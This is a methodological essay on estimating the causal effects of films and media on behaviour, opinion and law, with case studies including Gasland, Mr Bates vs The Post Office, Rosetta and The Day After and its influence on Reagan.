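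In laboratory experiments, people who watch violent clips behave more aggressively than people who watch other clips. Violent films can still reduce assaults, because the experiments compare them with other films and not with what the audience would otherwise have done that evening. Suppose that out of 100,000 young men, 20 would commit an assault after an evening in a bar, 12 after a violent film and 10 after a gentle one. An experiment comparing the two films would find that violence on screen causes 2 more assaults, but a violent blockbuster that drew the same men out of bars would prevent 8. Under some assumptions about who chooses which film, Dahl and DellaVigna find that violent films lead to more crime than non-violent ones, but that this effect is smaller than the effect of keeping people away from more dangerous activities.

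A political film can also replace a programme that would itself have affected viewers. If a drama about nuclear war replaces a news programme about arms talks, viewers might know less about the talks than they would have without the drama, even if an experiment shows that the drama is informative.

Crime did not rise on the following Monday and Tuesday or over the next three weeks, so the fall in assaults was not just a delay. But the study cannot measure the effect of violent films over many years. If they slowly made young men more aggressive, assaults would rise on every day, including days when no violent film was showing, and comparing days would not reveal the increase. This is a serious limitation for using daily audiences to study views on policy, which often change slowly, or laws, which nearly always do.

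### Weather on the opening weekend

Researchers can also use weather, because it changes how many people see a film for reasons unrelated to the film. Duncan Gilchrist and Emily Sands used it to study how cinema audiences grow. Fewer people go to the cinema when the weather on opening weekend is unusually pleasant than when it is bad. Gilchrist and Sands found that each additional viewer on the opening weekend led to about one more over the next five weekends, almost entirely in the same area. They think this is partly because people want to see what their friends have seen.

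In principle, researchers could use the same method to study policy attitudes. If it rained in Boston and was sunny in Chicago when a film about nuclear weapons opened, they could compare how opinion changed in the two cities, and make the same comparison between other cities across the country. They would need to use the difference from each city's normal weather for the time of year, because a city's usual climate may be related to its politics.

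The main difficulty is that the effect is likely to be small. Suppose that rain raises the share of people who see the film from 10% to 11%, and that the film raises support for talks by 10 percentage points among its viewers. Support would be only 0.1 points higher in the rainy places. A survey would need about 8 million people to have a good chance of detecting that difference, even if the weather affected nothing else.

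Records that cover everyone would be more practical than a survey. Petition signatures, donations or messages to legislators might work if they came with dates and postcodes, as the carbon offset purchases in Jacobsen's study did. Researchers could also combine many films, as Dahl and DellaVigna did with ten years of blockbusters. But they were studying the effect of violent films, which studios release all the time, and studios have made few major films about any one policy.

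The estimate is also valid only if rain affects opinion solely by changing who sees the film. Rain could violate this assumption by keeping people at home watching the news or by reducing attendance at a protest. For a film about climate change, a hot weekend could affect viewers' opinions directly. Even if none of this happens, the estimate applies only to people who go to the cinema because the weather is bad. They are probably less interested in the subject than people who would have gone anyway, and the film may affect them differently.

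### Checks on these designs

Readers should ask to see the trends for several years before the release. In the *16 and Pregnant* dispute, the trends before the show did not differ significantly when the data started in 2005, but they did when Jaeger and colleagues started in 2003. Kearney and Levine reply that ten years of earlier data are a poor basis for judging 18 months of births, and that no result will hold for every period. That is fair, but a result should still hold when two years are added. How the graph is drawn also matters. Kearney and Levine's original graph showed the whole year before the show as a single point, which made the drop look steeper.

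Researchers should report every placebo date they tried, with its margin of error. Jaeger and colleagues' 2018 paper left out the eight earliest dates in their 2016 paper, seven of which had shown no significant effect even at the 10% level. A placebo can also be a time of day. Dahl and DellaVigna found only a small effect on crime between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., when few people are at the cinema. If crime had fallen just as much during those hours as at other times, something other than the films would have been responsible.

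A placebo outcome is one that the film should not affect but that would change if a rival explanation were true. For a film about nuclear weapons, it might be opinion on taxes. If that also moved to the left where the film was popular, those places were probably becoming more left-wing in general. The test can mislead if the film does affect the placebo outcome. According to Jaeger and colleagues, Jennifer Trudeau compared births to girls of 15 and 16 with births to women of 19 and 20 and found no effect of *16 and Pregnant*. But the older group watched it too, so the comparison could have hidden a real effect.

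If the study uses an instrument, readers should also check how strongly it changes exposure. Researchers usually report an F-statistic, and by a common rule of thumb, a value below 10 suggests the instrument is weak. With a weak instrument, a small chance difference in the outcome produces a large estimated effect, because the calculation divides it by a small change in viewing. Weather on one opening weekend could easily be too weak an instrument. MTV's earlier ratings predicted the audience for *16 and Pregnant* well, but even a strong instrument can give the wrong answer if it is related to the outcome other than through viewing.

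## Measuring effects on legislation

A study of births or assaults can draw on thousands of events, but a country usually passes a particular law once, if at all. Even the United States has only 50 state legislatures to compare. Laws also take a long time to pass. If a film comes out in 2020 and a law on its subject passes in 2025, an election, a court ruling or a scandal in between could explain the law just as well.

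Film-makers also tend to choose issues that are already attracting attention. A broadcaster is more likely to pay for a drama about an injustice once journalists have uncovered it and courts have started to rule on it, which is also when legislators are more likely to act. A film and a law can appear close together because they have the same causes.

### Base rates and success stories

Suppose 1,000 films about political issues come out, and legislators would pass a new law on 5% of those issues within five years anyway. Even if none of the films has any effect, 50 will seem to have worked. Their makers can tell a convincing story about each one, with a premiere, an outcry and a vote, while few people will hear about the other 950.

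If films raise the chance of a law from 5% to 6%, laws will follow 60 of every 1,000 films, but only 10 of those laws would have failed without the film. Researchers couldn't identify those 10 from a list of the 60. They would have to follow about 8,000 issues with a film and 8,000 similar issues without one just to establish that films had an effect on average. Similar issues would also be difficult to find. If film-makers avoid subjects that nobody cares about, perhaps only 2% of the issues without a film lead to a law. Films would then appear to more than double the chance of a law, from 2% to 5%, even if they had no effect.

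Vasi, Walker and colleagues (2015) note in *No Fracking Way!* that hundreds of political documentaries come out every year and that most provoke little discussion or activism. They also mention a Californian proposal, nicknamed the "Blackfish bill" after a documentary, to stop SeaWorld keeping orcas. The nickname shows that people connected the bill with the film, but not that the bill depended on it.

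### *Gasland* and local bans on fracking

Researchers have more cases to compare when towns can set the policy themselves. Vasi and colleagues studied *Gasland* (2010), Josh Fox's documentary about fracking, which extracts natural gas from shale by forcing water, sand and chemicals into the rock. Its best-known scenes show people who live near gas wells setting fire to their tap water. By the time of the study, more than 240 cities in the region of the Marcellus Shale, a huge gas-bearing formation in the eastern United States, had banned fracking.

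The researchers followed 3,322 cities in New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia on each of 1,038 days between July 2010 and May 2013. Fox gave them the dates and places of the film's local screenings. They took anti-fracking events from an activist website and most of the bans from a campaign group's records. They tested whether events and bans were more likely after a screening within five miles, adjusting for population, income, unemployment, voting, nearby gas wells and other traits.

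In the two months after a screening, anti-fracking events were about 45% more frequent than those traits would predict. Over four months, the increase was about 19%. Cities with more events were more likely to ban fracking. Events were about 14 times as likely on the day of a screening, but this figure may mean little because the researchers counted any gathering to organise opposition, which could include the screening itself or a discussion afterwards.

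Vasi and colleagues conclude that screenings led to bans indirectly, by encouraging local campaigns. They found a statistically significant association between screenings and bans that was no longer significant after they adjusted for the number of campaign events. But the adjustment only reduced the association from 0.63 to 0.51 on the model's scale, leaving about four fifths of it, and each figure has a margin of error of about 0.5. The study therefore can't show how much of any effect came through the events. Glynn's warning about averages also applies, because screenings may have led to more events in some towns while events led to bans in others.

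Selection bias is the larger problem. Local people arranged many of the screenings, and city councillors in New York and Pittsburgh arranged some. A councillor who hosts a screening may already be planning a ban. A group that books a hall for the film in March and holds a rally in April will increase the number of events even if the film persuades nobody. The researchers found a similar effect on events when they matched cities with screenings to cities without them, but the traits they measured could not fully capture how advanced a local campaign already was. A distributor could solve this by choosing at random which of the interested towns get the film first.

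The comparison also leaves out *Gasland*'s national release. HBO broadcast it in June 2010, before the data on cities began, and probably reached more than a million people, whereas each local screening reached a few hundred at most. More than half of the newspaper articles that mentioned fracking that month also mentioned the film. But articles on fracking used the word "water" less often than in the previous month, and hardly ever mentioned a ban. So the film may have helped fracking get newspaper coverage without persuading journalists to present the issue as the film did.

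Cities were more likely to ban fracking if others nearby had already done so. If a screening led one town to pass a ban and its neighbours copied it, comparing the town with those neighbours would understate the film's effect. The bans also varied in importance. New York had a statewide moratorium that took precedence over local permits, so a town's own ban may have changed little at first. Only New York and Vermont had stopped fracking statewide, which is too few states for a similar study of state laws.

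### Synthetic control and permutation tests

Sometimes only one state or country gets a film, or it gets far more attention there than elsewhere. Researchers can then compare that place with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other places that matches it in the years before the film. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If place 1 gets the film and wⱼ is the weight on place j, the estimated effect in year t is:

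Y₁ₜ − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ

Here is an invented example, which counts the bills that legislators introduce on police custody. The film comes out in state A at the end of the third year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 20 |
| State B | 8 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| State C | 14 | 16 | 18 | 19 |
| Synthetic A (two thirds B, one third C) | 10 | 12 | 14 | **15** |

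Neither B nor C resembles A, but the mixture matches A exactly for three years. The mixture predicts 15 bills in year 4, so the estimated effect of the film is five bills. This estimate is right only if A would have continued to match the mixture without the film.

To test whether five is unusual, researchers can use a permutation test. They pretend that each of the other states got the film instead, build a synthetic control for each, and count how many have a gap at least as large as A's. Suppose there are 20 states, including A, and A has the largest gap. If the film had no effect and each state was equally likely to have the largest gap, the chance that it would be A is one in 20, a p-value of 0.05.

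With one treated state among 20, a permutation test cannot produce a p-value below 0.05, however large the effect is. A p-value of 0.01 would require 100 states. Ang avoided this limit in his study of lynchings because the film reached hundreds of counties and he could reshuffle its arrival dates.

The method suits outcomes that vary every year, such as spending or the number of bills. It is much less useful for a single law. Before the film, no country has the law, so they all score zero and any mixture of the other countries matches the film's country perfectly. The match therefore doesn't show which countries were close to passing the law. If three of 20 countries then pass it, including the one with the film, the p-value is 3/20, or 0.15.

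### Evidence from news coverage

Some of the best evidence on how media affect national debate and government decisions comes from news rather than drama. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White 2017) describes an experiment with 48 mostly small US news outlets. Groups of these outlets agreed to publish articles on subjects the researchers had approved, on dates the researchers chose at random.

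The articles led to 13,166 additional Twitter posts on the broad policy area over the following week. That is 62.7% of a normal day's posts, so the average increase over the seven days was about 9%. Because the dates were random, this is strong evidence that journalism affects what people discuss. But more discussion of a policy doesn't necessarily change it, and a studio can't release dozens of similar films on random dates.

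In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 and found that U.S. government relief depended on whether a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. The Olympics do not change how much help the victims need, so a crowded news day can serve as an instrument for coverage. Deadlier disasters were more likely to get coverage, but the type of disaster also mattered. The researchers estimate that a food shortage must kill 38,920 people for every one killed by a volcano to get the same expected coverage (quoted in the blog post *Natural disasters and news media bias*, 2017).

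Eisensee and Strömberg argue that news coverage is the only plausible explanation for the pattern in relief. The other events themselves might also have distracted officials, though the Olympics seem unlikely to have occupied disaster officials for long. Applying the result to laws is the bigger difficulty, because officials can send relief quickly and faced this decision thousands of times, while a law needs a majority in the legislature and may face organised opponents.

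Cook and colleagues' study of a single media event, which covered policymakers as well as the public, is a better model for studying one film. If researchers know a film's release date in advance, they could use the same approach by interviewing legislators and their staff before and after it comes out.

### Process tracing

For a law that has already passed, researchers often have to rely on process tracing, which tests a causal claim about one case by looking for the documents and events that would be expected if the claim were true. Historians can use it, for example, to ask whether *The Day After* influenced President Reagan.

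In a hoop test, researchers look for evidence that must exist if the claim is true. If a film led a minister to propose a law, the minister must have known about the film first. Showing that the minister didn't know about it would nearly rule the claim out, but showing that the minister did would prove little, because ministers hear about many films that don't influence them. In a smoking-gun test, researchers look for evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false, such as a private memo in which the minister proposes the law because of the film. Such a memo would nearly prove the claim, but ministers seldom write such things down, so failing to find one proves little.

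Bayes' rule shows how much each result should change a researcher's mind. It multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the ratio between the chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true and the chance of finding it if the claim is false. Suppose that a researcher starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the film mattered:

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the film mattered | Chance if it did not | New estimate if found | New estimate if not found |
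|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minister knew about the film | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| A memo credits the film | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. If the researcher had started at 5%, the memo would have raised the estimate only to 51%. Someone who begins with a famous success story and ignores the films that failed is likely to start too high.

### *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*

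In 1999 the British Post Office began to introduce Horizon, an accounting system whose faults could falsely show money missing from a branch. Prosecutors used its records against the sub-postmasters who ran the branches, and courts convicted more than 900 of them. In January 2024 the television network ITV broadcast *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a drama about Alan Bates and the other sub-postmasters who fought back. Within days, the government promised a law to quash the convictions.

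| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2009 | A computing magazine reports sub-postmasters' complaints about Horizon |
| December 2019 | The High Court rules that Horizon had bugs and errors |
| April 2021 | The Court of Appeal quashes 39 convictions |
| 2022 | A public inquiry begins hearing evidence |
| 14 December 2023 | An official advisory board asks the government to overturn all the convictions |
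| 1 January 2024 | ITV begins broadcasting the drama |
| 8 January 2024 | MPs discuss the drama and the convictions in the House of Commons |
| 10 January 2024 | The government announces that it will legislate |
| May 2024 | Parliament passes the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act |

The claim that the drama gave ministers the idea fails a hoop test. Christopher Hodges, who chaired the advisory board, had already written to Alex Chalk, the justice secretary. In *Post Office Convictions* (2023), Hodges pointed out that only 93 people had cleared their names and called overturning all the convictions the only viable approach. The courts had quashed 39 convictions on one day in April 2021 and at most 54 others by December 2023. If all 54 came in the 32 months after April 2021, clearing the remaining 800 or so at the same pace would have taken about 40 years. The government cited the board's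 recommendation when it wrote to MPs on 10 January in *Addressing the Post Office Horizon Scandal* (2024).

A narrower claim is that the drama led ministers to accept the recommendation, or to accept it sooner. This claim passes the obvious hoop tests, since the announcement came after the broadcast and politicians were talking about the drama. The government's position also seems to have changed in early January. According to a commentary in the New Law Journal, Chalk first said the government would use exceptional methods only after ruling out every other possibility. Within a day or so, the government had committed to quashing the convictions through legislation. Chalk's caution would be hard to explain if ministers had already settled on this in December.

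Earlier events in the same case offer a rough comparison. A journalist covering the scandal had expected the story to become huge when the court quashed the 39 convictions in 2021, but it did not (*Political leaders respond to Post Office drama as matter is debated*, Post Office Scandal newsletter). The public inquiry also went relatively unnoticed for almost two years, until the drama brought the scandal to public attention (*Post Office Horizon IT scandal inquiry*, Computer Weekly). Neither event led to a general law, but they may have been necessary for the drama to have its effect. If ITV had shown it in 2015, before any court had ruled that Horizon was unreliable, ministers could have dismissed it as one side of a dispute.

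The most direct evidence is what ministers said later. Kevin Hollinrake was the minister for the Post Office at the time. In *First Witness Statement of Kevin Hollinrake*, Hollinrake (2024) told the public inquiry that the government had been working on several changes before the broadcast, including the quashing of about 700 convictions, but that the series was "very helpful in securing some of the changes". He had campaigned on the issue as a backbencher and had good reason to stress his own work, which makes his acknowledgement of the series somewhat more credible. He did not specify which changes it had helped to secure.

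Kemi Badenoch, the minister in charge of Hollinrake's department, was more direct, telling the inquiry that the drama had turned "a value-for-money question" into "a public perception question", according to The Independent. But she was talking about compensation, not the law on convictions, and work on compensation had begun earlier. *Second Witness Statement of Rt. Hon Kemi Badenoch MP* (2024) describes her asking the Treasury in August 2023 for fixed payments of £100,000 to a group of claimants, and meeting some resistance. The government had also announced upfront offers of £600,000 to people with overturned convictions before the drama started, according to the Post Office's *Horizon compensation figures at year-end 2023* (2023).

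The Independent reported that ministers denied in January that public anger over the programme had made them act. The denial is weak evidence because few governments like to admit that they ignored an injustice until it appeared on television. Praise for the drama from people involved in it is also weak evidence. One example is PoliticsHome's *It shouldn't have taken an ITV drama to finally exonerate victims*, written by an MP who played himself in the drama.

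The drama very likely brought the law forward. Parliament might have passed a similar law a year or two later without it, because the board had already made the case and the inquiry was still hearing evidence. If Badenoch's account of compensation also applies to the convictions, the drama worked mainly by angering the public, which gave ministers a reason to hurry. The general election due within about a year may have made them more sensitive to that anger.

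Several things made this law unusually easy to pass. Courts had already established that Horizon was faulty, and an official body had proposed a specific remedy. All the main parties supported the bill, according to the House of Lords Library (2024), although some lawyers objected to Parliament overruling the courts. It would be much harder for a drama to bring about a law on an issue that divides the parties, or one for which nobody has prepared legislation.

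### *Rosetta* and Belgium's youth employment plan

*Rosetta* (1999), by the Belgian brothers Jean-Pierre and Luc Dardenne, follows a young woman who is desperate for a job. It won the top prize at Cannes in May 1999, and that autumn the Belgian government adopted a youth employment scheme known as the Rosetta plan. The Australian film museum ACMI says the film was so controversial that it forced the government to change the law.

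The dates do not rule this out, because the government presented the plan after the prize. Eurofound's *Rosetta plan launched to boost youth employment* (1999) reports that Laurette Onkelinx, who had become employment minister that summer, presented it on 22 September. The cabinet approved a bill on 12 November.

But the film-makers reject the story. In The Independent's *The secret of the Dardenne brothers' Palme d'Or success*, Jean-Pierre Dardenne calls the timing "pure chance" and says a bill was already going through when the minister used their award to name it. Far Out's *'Rosetta'* quotes him telling the Guardian much the same. Folamour's *Once upon a time… Rosetta*, which describes a documentary about the film, also says Onkelinx had an existing scheme renamed after the film.

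The Dardennes had no obvious reason to play down their influence, but they did not work in the ministry, and these accounts do not include the date when officials first drafted the plan. A draft from before May 1999 would show that the prize did not prompt the plan, though the film could still have helped the bill to pass. If officials began work in July, the film could have influenced them, although a new minister might have proposed a jobs plan anyway.

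Eurofound mentions *Rosetta* only to explain the plan's nickname, and it describes other reasons for the plan. In 1998, 72,000 of the 133,000 people under 25 who had finished their studies were still unemployed six months later, and the bill was in line with European Union guidelines on employment. The bill's details also changed for reasons unrelated to the film. Onkelinx first wanted firms to hire one young person for every 25 workers. After employers objected, the government applied the requirement only to firms with more than 50 workers and cut it from 4% of the workforce to 3%.

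Later accounts disagree about what the law did, which shows why researchers should at least check what a law says before crediting a film with it. Far Out describes a ban on paying teenagers less than the minimum wage. Eurofound's much more detailed report describes hiring quotas, fines and lower social security contributions, but no such ban.

The evidence that *Rosetta* affected policy is therefore much weaker than the evidence for *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*. The British government's position appears to have changed just after the broadcast, and a minister involved later said that the series had helped. In Belgium, there is good evidence that the film gave the plan its name, but hardly any that it led the country to adopt the plan. Onkelinx may have chosen the name because it made it easier to win support for the plan, in which case the film could have helped the law a little without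 inspiring it.

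## The Day After and nuclear policy

Few films get as much credit for changing policy as *The Day After*. In *How 'The Day After' brought Americans together*, Lowry wrote for CNN that it "almost surely contributed to hastening the end of the Cold War". The film could have done this by turning Americans against nuclear weapons, or by directly influencing President Ronald Reagan, who watched it six weeks before the public did. Surveys can test whether the film changed public opinion, but evidence that it influenced Reagan has to come from diaries, memos and dates.

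### The broadcast and the campaigns around it

ABC showed *The Day After* on Sunday 20 November 1983. The film follows farmers, students and hospital staff in and around Kansas City and Lawrence, Kansas, as a crisis in Germany turns into a nuclear war. Survivors then fall ill from radiation. The film never makes clear which side was to blame. David Craig, who has researched the film, said in GBH's *Forty years after "The Day After"* (2023) that the Defense Department would help with the production only if the script blamed the Soviets, and that the makers refused. Overpeck (2012), in *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'*, estimates that about 100 million people watched, including more than half of all American adults.

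The audience was so large partly because people had been arguing about the film for weeks. A large protest movement was calling for a nuclear freeze, an agreement by both superpowers to stop adding to their nuclear weapons. Its members passed around pirated copies of the film, organised viewing parties and sent discussion kits to local groups. Doctors from one antinuclear group appeared on more than 150 television programmes and 100 radio programmes around the time of the broadcast. On the other side, the evangelist Jerry Falwell demanded airtime for supporters of deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate.

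The White House also prepared a response. A folder in the Reagan Library's *The Day After* (2022) contains a memo of 3 November from Kevin Hopkins, who ran the White House Office of Policy Information, to Edwin Meese, a senior adviser to Reagan. Hopkins had seen the film and thought it could have a "significant effect on public opinion". He advised conservatives not to mock the film or attack ABC, because viewers would find such complaints petty. He also suggested that Reagan speak on television for five minutes just before the film began. In the speech Hopkins drafted, Reagan would argue that everything in the film could still happen under a freeze, because thousands of warheads would remain.

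Secretary of State George Shultz gave the official response on *Viewpoint*, a live discussion programme that ABC showed straight after the film. Shultz said the film showed why nuclear war was unacceptable, and that American policy had rested on this idea for decades. A panel then debated the subject. It included the astronomer Carl Sagan, the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the conservative writer William F. Buckley and the Holocaust survivor Elie Wiesel. Millions of people therefore saw the film together with the government's reply, which makes the film's effect harder to isolate.

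### Surveys of the public

The survey closest to the broadcast found no noticeable change in views on defence, armaments or nuclear war. For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith, Adams and colleagues (1986) telephoned random national samples before and after the film on the evening it aired. They also looked at messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new mass movement. The one surprise was a gain for Reagan, which they called a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, the tendency to support a leader when the country seems to be in danger.

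Interviewing people only hours apart leaves little time for other news to change their minds, but it misses effects that emerge later, as people think about the film or discuss it with friends. Weeks of publicity preceded the first interviews, so the comparison also leaves out any effect the publicity had already had. People who kept watching ABC after the film saw Shultz, so his appearance may explain some of Reagan's gain.

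Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more salient to people, and they thought they had less chance of surviving one, had less desire to survive, and felt less able to help prevent one through political action. Even so, they were more likely than before to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

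That combination is odd, because people who feel powerless usually have less reason to act. Someone could still feel obliged to write to Congress even if she believed her letter would achieve little. But Schofield and Pavelchak measured intentions, and Crossen and colleagues found no surge in messages and calls that amounted to a new movement. Many of the intentions probably never led to action, as with the cinema-goers in Norwich who wanted to do something about climate change.

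The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman also interviewed the same people before and after the broadcast. They too found that the salience of nuclear war changed more than attitudes to policy. They also found that news coverage and discussion of the film had more influence than watching it, but this result needs some caution because people who were already growing more worried about nuclear war probably read and talked more about the film.

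The three studies' findings are reasonably consistent. Crossen and colleagues mostly asked people which policies they favoured and found little change, while the two panel studies also measured how much the issue mattered to people and how they felt about it.

The film also did not cause the panic that some psychologists and politicians had feared. Telephone hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls, according to Overpeck. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986) reports a random telephone survey of parents the night after the broadcast. The film was not very upsetting overall, but older children were more upset than younger ones, presumably because they understood more of what it implied.

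### Why high support for a freeze limited the film's effect

By 1982, polls suggested that as many as eight in ten Americans supported a nuclear freeze, which left the film few people to convert. If it had persuaded a quarter of the remaining 20%, a remarkable result for one evening, support would have risen from 80% to 85%. Surveying 500 people before the film and another 500 afterwards would miss a change of that size about half the time, because the margin of error for the change is about 5 points. Craig told GBH that the film caused a "nominal shift" in opinion, but that the public already strongly favoured disarmament.

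A shortage of opponents is only part of the explanation. About as many people doubted that the Soviet Union would honour a freeze as supported one, and the film gave the doubters no reason to trust the Soviets. It showed how terrible a nuclear war would be, but most people on both sides already believed that and disagreed about how to prevent one. Reagan's officials could therefore agree with almost everything in the film and present it as an argument for keeping a strong deterrent.

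Two families that had taken opposite sides in public demonstrations discussed the film on American public television. Both thought it favoured disarmament. The family that supported a nuclear freeze hoped it would shake people out of complacency, while the other called it propaganda and said it had not changed their minds. Two families are too few to show how the country reacted, but they illustrate how viewers can understand a film's message in the same way and still judge it by the opinions they already hold.

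Results for a later ABC drama also suggest that lack of room for opinions to move was not the only obstacle to changing them. *Amerika* (1987), a miniseries about the United States under Soviet occupation, came close to being a conservative reply to *The Day After*. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987) reports Adams's surveys before and after it. Beforehand, 45% of people thought the country spent too much on its armed forces, 15% too little and 39% about the right amount. Among those who watched, the figures afterwards were 42%, 15% and 42%. Most people had room to move towards supporting higher spending, but hardly any did.

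High support also meant that converting more people would have put little extra pressure on the government. Reagan had opposed a freeze when about 80% of the public supported it, and he had little reason to give way at 85%. The film could have had more influence by making the issue more important to people who already favoured a freeze, so that they voted on it. None of these studies followed people until the November 1984 election, when Reagan won 49 of the 50 states. The film may have changed some votes, but too few to affect the outcome.

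### No unexposed comparison group

Many of the changes Schofield and Pavelchak found appeared across their whole sample, including people who had not watched the film. The two researchers suggest that the controversy around the film contributed to its impact. If so, people who missed it were not an unexposed comparison group, because they had read about it, seen it on magazine covers or heard colleagues discuss it. The researchers who studied *Oppenheimer* in Italy faced a milder version of the same problem.

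But other nuclear news broke the same month. The United States was about to install new missiles in Western Europe, and on 23 November the Soviet Union walked out of the talks on limiting them. News of the walkout could have made nuclear war more salient to everyone, even if the film had not aired.

Comparing viewers with non-viewers cannot show how much of the change common to both groups came from coverage of the film, as in the invented treaty survey. Interviewing more people would not help, because everyone lived through both the coverage and the missile news.

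The interviews before the film do not provide a clean baseline either, because the *Los Angeles Times* had published an anguished review a month before the broadcast and activists had been organising since the summer.

Beliefs about the likelihood of war had also been changing for longer than these studies could measure. In a master's thesis, Powell found that Americans' expectations of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film appeared. If the film slowed that fall for a few weeks, a simple before-and-after comparison might show no change and miss the effect.

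Comparing viewers with non-viewers can be misleading if a film's publicity also affects the non-viewers. Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, questioned 63 students before and after they watched the film, and another 316 who had not seen it. Viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons. Non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare, possibly because the publicity made them think about the subject without seeing the film's images of its consequences. If so, subtracting the change among non-viewers from the change among viewers would overstate the film's effect on viewers, because part of the difference would come from the publicity.

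Non-viewers were also unusual, since most adults watched the film. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* found that people who felt they had more control over political events were more likely to watch. A survey taken only afterwards could therefore wrongly suggest that the film had increased its viewers' sense of control. The same research used a quasi-experimental comparison and found no effect of watching the film on attitudes or behaviour.

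The evidence on public opinion is good enough to reject the claim that *The Day After* turned Americans against Reagan's nuclear policy. The film probably made nuclear war more salient for a time, but the studies can't separate its effect from those of its publicity and the missile crisis in Europe.

### What Reagan wrote about the film

The film could still have influenced policy if it changed one mind in the White House. The main dates are:

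| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1981 | Reagan asks military leaders to work on the plan for responding to a nuclear attack |
| November 1981 | The United States proposes eliminating both sides' intermediate-range missiles in Europe |
| March 1983 | Reagan calls the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announces research on missile defence |
| 1 September 1983 | A Soviet fighter shoots down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board |
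| 10 October 1983 | Reagan watches *The Day After* |
| 7–11 November 1983 | NATO holds the exercise Able Archer 83 |
| 18 November 1983 | Military leaders brief Reagan on the nuclear war plan |
| 20 November 1983 | ABC broadcasts the film |
| 23 November 1983 | The Soviet Union leaves the missile talks in Geneva |
| 16 January 1984 | Reagan gives a conciliatory speech on relations with the Soviet Union |
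| March 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the treaty on intermediate-range missiles |

Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David. That day he wrote in *Diary Entry* (Reagan, 1983) that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Many popular accounts omit the rest of the entry. He could not say whether the film would help the "anti nukes", but he concluded that the country must do "all we can to have a deterrent" and make sure that there was never a nuclear war.

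Reagan's diary entry about *The Day After* is strong evidence that the film affected how he felt, because he wrote it in private on the day he saw the film and had no reason to flatter the film-makers. But keeping a deterrent was already his policy, so the entry is weak evidence that the film changed it. He might well have written the same words whether or not the film later influenced his decisions.

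By 18 November, two days before the broadcast, Reagan was treating the film as a public relations problem. His *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day calls it "anti-nuke" propaganda and describes the administration's plan as "we're going to take it over". Shultz would go on television and say that the film showed why the government should keep doing what it was doing. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for the day of the broadcast mentions an old Robin Hood film he watched that afternoon, but does not mention *The Day After*.

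The entry for 18 November also describes a briefing on the complete plan for a nuclear attack, which Reagan found "most sobering". He would have received this briefing without the film, because military leaders had been working on the plan since he requested it in October 1981, though some people have connected the two because of their timing. The film may have made the briefing more vivid, and Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the events it described resembled those on screen. A film could plausibly influence a president in this way, but its effect would be almost impossible to separate from that of the briefing.

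In his memo of 3 November, Hopkins urged Meese and the president to watch the film if they had not already done so. Reagan had seen it more than three weeks earlier, but Hopkins, who was working on the White House's response, apparently did not know that. If the film had prompted Reagan to rethink his nuclear policy, he had not yet started a discussion that reached this part of his staff, though he may have confided in a smaller group.

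The administration also went ahead with installing the new missiles in Europe, which Reagan thought would push the Soviets to resume negotiations. Overpeck concludes from this that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy. According to Overpeck's summary of the memoirs, the main change Reagan described was that he ordered faster research on missile defence after realising that some officers on both sides thought a nuclear war could be won. Missile defence was already his project, and it later became one of the main obstacles to an arms agreement with Gorbachev. If the film strengthened his commitment to it, that was not the effect the freeze movement had wanted.

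### Whether Reagan reversed his policy

The best scholarly case for the film's influence comes from Beth Fischer's book *The Reagan Reversal*, summarised in a Hoover Institution article that disagrees with her. On 31 October 1983, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam described the Soviet Union as the greatest threat to American and world security. On 16 January 1984, Reagan instead stressed the two countries' "common interests" and treated nuclear war as the main danger. Fischer thinks the administration reversed its policy between those dates, more than a year before Gorbachev came to power.

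Fischer considers three explanations for the change in Reagan's policy. Reagan may have wanted to seem more peaceful in an election year, or Shultz and the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, may have taken control of policy. She prefers the third, that Reagan himself changed course after a series of shocks: the destruction of the Korean airliner, the film, the war-plan briefing and the Soviet reaction to Able Archer. These shocks drew on his long-standing hatred of nuclear weapons.

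In this account, the film is one of four shocks within three months, so even if Fischer is right about the reversal, it could have happened without the film. The dates also weaken the case for the film's influence. Reagan saw it on 10 October, but the hard-line speech by Dam that marks the old policy in Fischer's account came three weeks later. However, Dam may not have known what the president was thinking, and a change of mind can take time to reach official speeches.

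The Hoover Institution article argues that Reagan's conciliatory tone was a change of tactics he had planned all along, not a reversal. He had said for years that the United States should rebuild its strength first and negotiate afterwards. The January speech followed that order. He first declared that the country had recovered from its military neglect in the 1970s, and then turned to cooperation. He had also made peace the stated goal of his strategy in speeches and broadcasts since 1975.

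Other documents support part of this view. In the speech where he called the Soviet Union an evil empire, Reagan also called for reducing and eventually eliminating the world's nuclear arsenals. The address Hopkins drafted in November 1983 could list two sets of arms talks that the administration had already begun. So the wish for disarmament clearly came before the film. It is harder to show that Reagan had always intended to change his tone in early 1984, because a politician who often says he wants strength and peace can later claim that almost any mixture of the two was part of the plan.

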